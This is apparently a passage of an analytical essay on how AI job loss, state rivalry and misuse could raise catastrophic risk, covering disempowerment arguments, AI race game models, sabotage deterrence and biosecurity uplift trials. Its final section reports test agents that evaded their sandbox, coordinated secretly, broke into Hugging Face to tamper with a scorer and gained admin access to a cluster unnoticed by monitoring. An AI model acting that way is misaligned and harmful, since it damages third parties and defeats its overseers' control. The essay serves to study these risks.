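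These studies give good reason to expect that large job losses would change how people vote. They don't show that governments would become unstable, because electing a different party is how a democracy normally responds to discontent. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) provides the closest evidence on weaker government, covering more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After financial crises, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average (from 10% to 13%, for example), government majorities shrank and parliaments became more polarised. The same did not happen after ordinary recessions or severe economic shocks unrelated to finance. Job losses alone are therefore not enough to produce these effects, and the kind of crisis seems to be what matters.

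AI might also hurt different people than Chinese imports and robots did. Imports and robots hurt manufacturing towns, where the people who lost work lived close together and could swing a district's vote. The workers who may be losing out to AI are young people looking for office jobs, and they live mostly in places where other work is available. It is not known whether they would vote as laid-off factory workers did.

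Nobody has observed the last step, from a weaker government to a catastrophe. The voting studies cover only elections, and no study has measured whether governments that lost support after an economic shock became worse at regulating dangerous technology. An analyst filling in the table for "weakened institutions" could use this research for the arrow from job loss, but would still have to invent the effect of weak institutions on the risk of losing control of AI, which was a doubling in the example.

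### When states and firms no longer need workers

Job loss could also do lasting harm without any riot or constitutional crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour. The paper argues that this dependence protects people more than anything they do deliberately, such as voting or boycotting, and that we overlook it because we have never been without it.

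Employers and governments depend on people's work, which gives people some power over them. Strikes work because employers lose output when workers stop. Governments that rely on taxes from wages have reason to educate people and keep them productive. Even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI could do all of this work, employers would lose little from a strike, and governments could rely on taxes from AI companies and put down protests without human soldiers or police.

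*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by analogy with the "resource curse", in which some states earn so much from oil that they have little reason to invest in their citizens or answer to them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), the incentive to invest in people would similarly fall if AI became the main source of production. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison, noting that a government that collects no taxes hears less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

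Oil states are the closest test of the argument, and the results are disputed. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with a turn to authoritarian rule. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and has remained one. If that example is a guide, people who secure strong claims on AI wealth while their work is still needed might keep those claims afterwards. But even the most oil-dependent government needs people as officials and soldiers, so the analogy may understate the effects of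 full automation.

People could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would do so in time. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on influencing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich. In what they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on benefits or investments but no longer decide much, because AI systems make most economic choices and politicians depend on AI to draft laws. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

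If people permanently lost their influence, that would be an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even if everybody survived. Job loss would then be part of the catastrophe itself, whereas job loss that causes political instability is a risk factor. The two problems would also need different remedies. Unemployment benefits might reduce political instability, but they would leave people dependent on whoever paid them.

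Current employment figures are weak evidence for or against this argument. Displacing 9% of workers over a decade, many of whom would find other jobs, would leave employers and governments as dependent on people as before. People lose their leverage only if AI can do nearly everything, including police work and soldiering, and payroll data don't measure how close AI is to that. Better warning signs would be a steady fall in labour's share of national income, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues offer a mechanism and some historical comparisons, but they don't estimate how likely the outcome is.

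### When oversight becomes nominal

Firms could also weaken human control by giving AI more authority, whether or not many people lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will eventually make faster and better decisions than humans about investment, suppliers and hiring. A company that insisted on checking each decision would then fall behind competitors that did not. Officials would face similar pressure from competition between states. People might formally remain in charge without understanding what they approve, like a manager who has to sign off on a thousand purchases a day.

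Commercial pressure can override a safeguard, as when Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake partly to compete with other firms' cars. There is less evidence on whether firms that replace workers with AI also stop checking its work. In an experiment by Rost and Stephany, managers at 1,435 German firms imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Some read that the tasks were standardised, and others that they required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and rated human oversight 0.15 points more important.

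Managers say they want more supervision where mistakes are harder to spot, which counts against the idea that they will hand over decisions carelessly. But they were answering a questionnaire about an imagined case, with no competitor undercutting them, and even then the difficulty of spotting mistakes made only a small difference to how much oversight mattered to them. Managers may also want oversight without being able to provide it. The experiment did not test whether a person reviewing the AI's output would catch its errors.

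The slowdown in junior hiring could make AI oversight harder later. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced workers they still value if AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace written knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would explain why older workers have kept their jobs. Those workers are best able to tell when an AI system is wrong. If firms stop training juniors now, fewer people will have that skill in twenty years, when AI may be making more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which firms and individuals who expect automation stop investing in skills, which makes automation more necessary. Nobody has yet measured such a decline in the ability to supervise AI.

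On this route, job loss and weak oversight both arise mostly because firms find it profitable to give work to AI. Finding new jobs for displaced workers would therefore do little to restore oversight. A rule requiring that qualified people review certain decisions, and have enough time to do so, would address weak oversight directly and might also save some jobs.

### How job loss could lower the risk

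Job loss might also make people demand limits on AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that fear for jobs was one reason regulation might delay transformative AI. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac polls reported in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 16% of workers were very or extremely worried about losing their own job to AI within a year, and another 40% had at least some concern. The same survey found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Because fear of job losses has grown faster than the losses themselves, instability or regulation could come before mass unemployment.

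Slower deployment would give developers more time to make AI controllable and governments more time to work out how people will keep their influence. Forecasts of gradual disempowerment may underrate pressure from workers to slow deployment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption would fail if workers who still had votes and leverage forced a halt.

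In the worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 4.0% without mass job loss and 6.4% with it. If job loss also led governments to pass rules that made AI safer, those rules would have to cut the risk by 37.5% just to bring it back to 4.0%. If governments passed them only half the time, the rules would have to cut the risk by 75% when passed to bring the average back to 4.0%. The numbers are invented, but if job loss weakened institutions as much as the example assumes, a modest law would not be enough to make job loss good for safety. Weaker government would also make the rules harder to pass and enforce.

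The effect on catastrophic risk also depends on what the rules require. A tax on replacing workers, or a law that keeps doctors in charge of diagnoses, could protect jobs and preserve some human oversight. Neither would stop a developer from training a dangerous system in its own data centre. Rules that require developers to test their most capable models would do more to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but would save hardly any jobs. Polls about job prospects don't show which kind of rule voters would support, or whether they would support either.

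People angry about lost work may also blame something other than AI. Funke and colleagues found that after financial crises voters were drawn to the far right, which often blames minorities and foreigners. A government under that pressure might restrict trade or immigration and leave AI alone. It might even speed up AI development in the name of competing with a foreign rival. I expect both responses in different countries, but none of the evidence shows which would be more common.

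### Whether loss of control is an extension of unemployment

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the news site Transformer, called loss of control and gradual disempowerment "natural extensions of power concentration and job displacement". A reader objected in the comments that loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers, which is different from people losing their jobs. The reader is right about the definition, but how much the objection weakens the article's claim depends on how job loss might lead to catastrophe.

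Job loss is a risk factor where it raises catastrophic risk through political instability. This doesn't require unemployment to turn into loss of control or to give an AI system harmful goals. The objection shows that "extension" is the wrong word, but it doesn't refute the causal claim, for which the evidence remains weak.

The objection applies most fully to lost leverage, because every AI system in that story could do exactly what its owner wanted and most people would still lose their influence once the owners no longer needed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless labels a similar path "gradual loss of control". In that path, widespread use of AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford to live, and no single AI system causes a defining event. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether "control" means that overseers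 can correct a particular system or that people in general can steer their society. Better techniques for making AI obey its overseers would reduce the risk of overseers losing control of a system, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would not be enough to prevent people from losing control of their society.

Job loss is most closely linked to catastrophic risk when it leaves human oversight of AI in name only. If nobody understands what a system is doing, nobody will notice when it starts acting against its overseers' intentions, and a firm that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand may be unable to switch the system off. Losing reviewers makes such behaviour harder to catch, but something else has to cause it. A developer could also lose control of a system in its own laboratory before any other firm had used it to replace workers, so a government that watched only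 the unemployment rate would have no warning.

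## How rivalry between states could raise or lower catastrophic risk

Rivalry between states can pressure a whole industry to skip tests to stay ahead of competitors, which makes developers more likely to lose control of an AI system. It could also lead to a war over AI, which would be a catastrophe even if every AI system worked as its makers intended. A measure that reduces one of these risks may not reduce the other.

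### Why competitors cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build the first very powerful AI as a game between several teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

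In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

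When µ is 2, abandoning all precautions is worth half the full range of capability. If two fully hostile teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each expects to win half the time. A team that cuts safety from 100% to 99% raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it also adds a one-point risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

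Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by taking more risk. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is 33%.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. The stronger team still wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the weaker team could catch up only by taking none. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. The average risk is 42%.

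The general rules, for n teams and with safety never above 1, are:

- nobody knows any capability: s = µ / (e × n)
- each team knows its own: s = c / (e × n − e + 1)
- everyone knows everything: the winner's s = its lead / e

With µ still at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
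| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the hostility between teams cuts the risk by almost half in both cases where there was any risk. Adding teams raises the risk, because a team that expects to win only a fifth of the time has less to lose from a disaster it causes. In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once teams know their own capability, making every team's capability public usually raises the risk, though it can lower it when hostility is low and skipping precautions matters more than skill.

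Whether information about rivals' capabilities raises risk depends on how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the competitor with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for races in which a small lead only improves the odds. In their model, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. On balance, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive. Inspectors who check that a rival is keeping to an arms control agreement may also reveal how close it is. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how much a lead of a few months in AI is worth, which is still unknown.

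These models show why a race could raise the risk of disaster, but their percentages depend on values of µ and e that nobody has measured. The models therefore can't confirm the assumption in the earlier worked example that a race would triple the risk of losing control.

### When safety research fails to make a race safer

In that game, teams choose once and then the race ends, but real states can wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology, and how powerful a version to use. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and use it without risk, unless its rival wins first.

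In one model of an AI race between two states, making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because the states become more willing to deploy its most powerful version. In an example where hostility is low and one state is ahead, both states hold back while the gap lasts if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. They use a weaker version if the trailing state catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, only the trailing state holds back. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

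Suppose engineers reduce the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16%. Both states then stop waiting, and with the settings in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even if the engineers got the risk of each deployment down to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the race would still be slightly more dangerous than it was at 21%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when a driver brakes later because the car has better brakes.

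Safety research is more likely to help when states are very hostile to each other, because they are already deploying the most dangerous version of AI and can hardly become more reckless. It is most likely to backfire when only the fear of an accident restrains them. A government in that position would want an agreement on deployment in place before its engineers announced a partial solution to the safety problem.

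The model also shows why the trailing state can be the more dangerous one. It waits if it is moderately hostile or hopelessly far behind. But if it is very hostile and fairly capable, it may gamble on an unsafe version of the technology because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues' game with full information has the opposite result, because a close rival forces the leader to cut precautions. The results differ partly because Stafford and colleagues let states wait, so two evenly matched states can both hold back in the hope of mastering the technology first.

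There is some evidence that people gamble more when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done, and their general appetite for risk did not by itself explain their choices. However, a person playing a game for modest stakes is a poor stand-in for a government with intelligence agencies, generals and an electorate.

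### Why an expected shift in power could start a war

A race can also end in war before anyone finishes it. The political scientist Robert Powell explained how what he called a commitment problem could cause this even if both states are rational and know that war is wasteful. If one state is about to become much stronger, the other may prefer to fight while it still can. The rising state could try to prevent war by promising to be generous later, but once it is stronger, nothing will make it keep the promise.

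An invented example shows when the problem is serious enough to cause a war. Two states dispute something worth 100 points now and another 100 later. If they fight now, the declining state has an 80% chance of winning all 200 points and loses 20 points in the fighting either way, so fighting is worth 140 to it (80% of 200, minus 20). If it waits, its chance of winning a later war drops to 20%, and it would expect to gain nothing from that war after its losses. The rising state will therefore leave it nothing later. Even if the rising state offers it all 100 points now, waiting is worth at most 100, so the declining state attacks.

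| Situation | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning will fall from 80% to 20% | 140 | 100 |
| Chance of winning will fall only to 70% | 140 | 150 |
| One-in-four chance that it will fall to 20% | 140 | 145 |
| It will fall to 20%, but war costs 100 points | 60 | 100 |

Both states would be better off with a deal that let the declining state keep 50 of the later points. They can't make that deal because the rising state could break it. The other rows show what would keep the peace without a binding promise: a smaller shift in power, doubt about whether the shift will happen, or a war too destructive to be worth starting, as nuclear weapons would make it.

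The argument applies to AI only if a state expects that its rival's AI will bring a large and lasting advantage and that an attack could prevent this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes scholars' concern that AI could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that it is very hard to predict how superintelligence would affect international relations, because both the technology and societies' responses to it are uncertain. This uncertainty weakens the case for attacking early, as the third row shows. The danger would grow if leaders became convinced, rightly or wrongly, that superintelligence was close and that whoever built it would dominate everyone else.

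A state that races to develop AI for its own security could give its rival a reason to attack. Competition between companies lacks this danger, because Google may cut precautions to beat OpenAI but will not use military force against it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that states could keep the peace by making sure that no state can win the AI race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack. If a state knows that its rivals will disable any project that threatens to give it a monopoly on power, it has less reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks on AI facilities. They say states already have the means and motive to threaten such projects,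 and that the resulting standoff could be stable if states maintained it carefully.

The commitment problem is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to be generous to its rival once it is more powerful. The threat of sabotage substitutes for that promise, because a declining state that can prevent the shift in power does not have to trust its rival. Sabotage would also give the declining state a less destructive alternative to war.

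But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in some respects. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate after it. A state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before the system is finished, when a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary commercial one. If it acts too early, it attacks a harmless project and may start the conflict it hoped to avoid, but if it waits for clearer evidence, it may find that the system is already finished.

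Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the state running it can repair the damage and start again. MAIM would become unstable if states learned to protect their projects. If a state saw a rival moving its computers underground, it would know that the chance to sabotage them was running out, and would have the same reason to strike early that MAIM was meant to remove. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the commentators cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, has proposed changes that MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

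MAIM would therefore work best if each side could see the other's projects, agree on which ones were threatening and damage them without causing a wider war. States that could agree on all this might be able to negotiate limits directly. The threat of sabotage could still help enforce those limits, much as the fear of retaliation has supported nuclear treaties.

### Military AI and nuclear decisions

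AI could also contribute to a war that neither side wanted. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an intelligence-analysis system that wrongly warns of an imminent attack and recommends striking first. If both sides used such systems, the systems could react to each other faster than people could intervene, as automated trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Early-warning systems caused false alarms several times during the Cold War, but people had time to doubt them.

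Rivalry between states can raise catastrophic risk because speed and safety conflict. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. He wanted them to be able to act even if communications failed, though he knew this raised the risk of someone starting a nuclear war by mistake. A military that lets AI make decisions in order to act before its enemy would be making a similar trade. Stafford and colleagues cite work suggesting that the danger is greatest just after AI makes a new military capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Competition encourages states to deploy AI during that period.

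In November 2026, Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted. Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. If both militaries complied, this would make a fully automated war less likely. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks, so it is unclear what would count as a breach. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

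Human involvement may also be nominal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A general with two minutes to approve a strike, like a manager who has to sign off on a thousand purchases a day, has little time to review each decision. Liao also said that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little basis for estimating its probability.

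### What companies and governments did in 2026

The race models assume that competitors cut safety to avoid falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' game with full information, in which only a team with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions without losing the race.

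The resemblance does not show how much of the change rivalry between states caused. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with Chinese developers, and would face commercial pressure even if America and China had excellent relations. The change also affected only one commitment, and a company that refuses to pause can still take other precautions.

Companies can escape some of this pressure if they all raise their standards together, because then none falls behind the others. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The outside auditors could give each company some assurance that the others were complying. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that thought it was falling behind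 could still lower its standards. The accord also covers no Chinese developer, and would do little to reduce the fear of falling behind China.

VOA reports that Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said that it had some bad elements and needed watching. Meanwhile, his government began discussing the risks with China. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to a Chinese official quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and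 China said it would be in November.

On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies could rent.

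Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to China's account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both promised more cooperation on AI. Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

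The summit fell within the November deadline, but these reports describe talks between the leaders and no separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in the form the governments had announced. The same day, America, China and Russia promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

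The two countries' agreements so far are better suited to preventing an accidental war than to slowing an AI race. A channel for reporting incidents could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack by the other, but it would not give either side a reason to delay a system it thought would put it ahead. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump told reporters the day after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", according to a CBS News report quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

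Shared testing methods could help two rival countries recognise a dangerous system before deploying it. Their effect on the race would depend on the results. Both governments would have more reason to wait if tests showed that a system was more dangerous than either had thought, but reassuring results could lead both to deploy sooner because they felt safer, an effect known as risk compensation.

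### When rivalry lowers the risk

Rivals can become more cautious if they fear the same disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states hold back when deploying the technology looks dangerous enough, even though they remain rivals. They need to believe that a disaster would be worse than losing and that rushing would make a disaster likely. America, China and Russia could reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" without becoming friends, because each expected to be among the victims. Leaders do not yet talk about AI this way. VOA reports that Trump called it "almost completely good". A leader who believes that has little reason to give up a chance of winning.

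Fear explains rivalry between states less well if they compete for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study of the space race that found that prestige was an important motive and suggested a possible parallel with AI. A government competing for prestige would not slow down merely because its rival had promised not to attack it.

A large lead could also lower the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a team that is far enough ahead takes full precautions, and a state that discovers it is far behind may give up. Supporters of racing also argue that overwhelming strength prevents war. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against sacrificing regulation to win the race, traces this idea to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. He argued that the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, and the weaker side would be foolish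 to fight.

Even if one side's dominance would lower the risk of catastrophe, the period before it would not necessarily be safe. The weaker side would be foolish to attack a rival that had already built a superintelligence, so it might attack earlier. The leader would also have to use its lead to improve safety. Bessent described America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for keeping the lead and leaves no obvious point at which America could use it to slow down.

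Rivalry also gives governments and companies a reason to invest in security. A developer that protects its models from foreign spies makes them harder for criminals and terrorists to steal too. Preventing theft matters more for software than for most weapons, because someone who steals a cyberweapon's code doesn't have to build anything, as they would with a stolen missile design. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the American government developed. This example also counts against rivalry, since America built those weapons to use against its rivals. Better security would also make AI projects harder to sabotage, which would weaken the kind of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

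Rivals may also be able to strike a bargain that needs no outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain holds because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the reward for winning is high, the states can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within a certain range.

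The plan for America and China to share testing methods is the beginning of such a bargain, but America is also restricting China's access to the chips it most wants. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right and Chinese leaders agree with him, they might accept a slower race in exchange for some of what they lack. If they think they are close enough to win by taking risks, they would be more likely to take them, judging by the models.

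## How misuse and early AI incidents bear on catastrophic risk

Misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe without a war or a race between developers, for example if a terrorist group used a model to build a weapon that killed millions of people. Misuse is also indirectly linked to the other dangers. A model that can break into computers for a criminal may also be able to break out of its developer's test environment. A government may blame the wrong state for an attack. An incident that frightens people, however, may make later ones less likely.

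### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons are especially worrying because a contagious disease can kill far more people than the attacker could reach directly. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they study harmless tasks that need similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that resembled the stages of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' filters for dangerous requests turned off.

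Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success or left it unchanged, but it probably did not triple it.

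The trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and found that bad advice was also a problem. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have got the planning right, but only 29 had used a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve finished, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56, although people who planned well may also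 have been better at practical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Newer models might therefore help novices more than the trial suggests, but that still has to be tested with people in a laboratory.

### Newer models and more skilled users

AI already gives novices much more help with work that they can do entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even some experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gap between this result and that of the laboratory trial is a reason not to infer practical ability from test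 scores.

Developers have to judge the danger before they release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developer, Reflection, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. The sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Comparing two models can show whether a new release adds to an existing danger, but not how much either improves on an internet search. Reflection has started laboratory trials of more capable models.

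Studying experts may also be more useful than studying novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help experts first and that this help matters more for existential risk. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI can amplify existing expertise. An organisation with trained staff and a working laboratory has already overcome the obstacles that stopped most of Hong and colleagues' participants.

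Some evidence suggests that skilled people seek this help. Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some kept trying after the model refused. But legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't establish that anyone meant harm. Separately, police in India investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots while planning to make a poison, but it is unclear whether the chatbots helped.

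These cases all involve people using AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence of an AI system starting a biological weapons project on its own.

Even a weapon that caused mass death might not cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Hong and colleagues' trial concerns a much earlier step, and it left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

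### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most detailed evidence of what AI can do in a cyberattack comes from an attack that no person ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) try to exploit software weaknesses to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its public products to find out what the models could do, but it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the controls, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

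Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

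The investigators looked for the agents' reasons in the text the models produce while working through a problem. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so as to trick or tamper with it. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat, but they had also read that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

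The difficulty of the test contributed to this behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part.

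The intrusion counts as a security incident because the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face had to respond as it would have to a human attacker. The intrusion is also evidence about control, because the agents went against the purpose of their task and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, six days after the main attack ended. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

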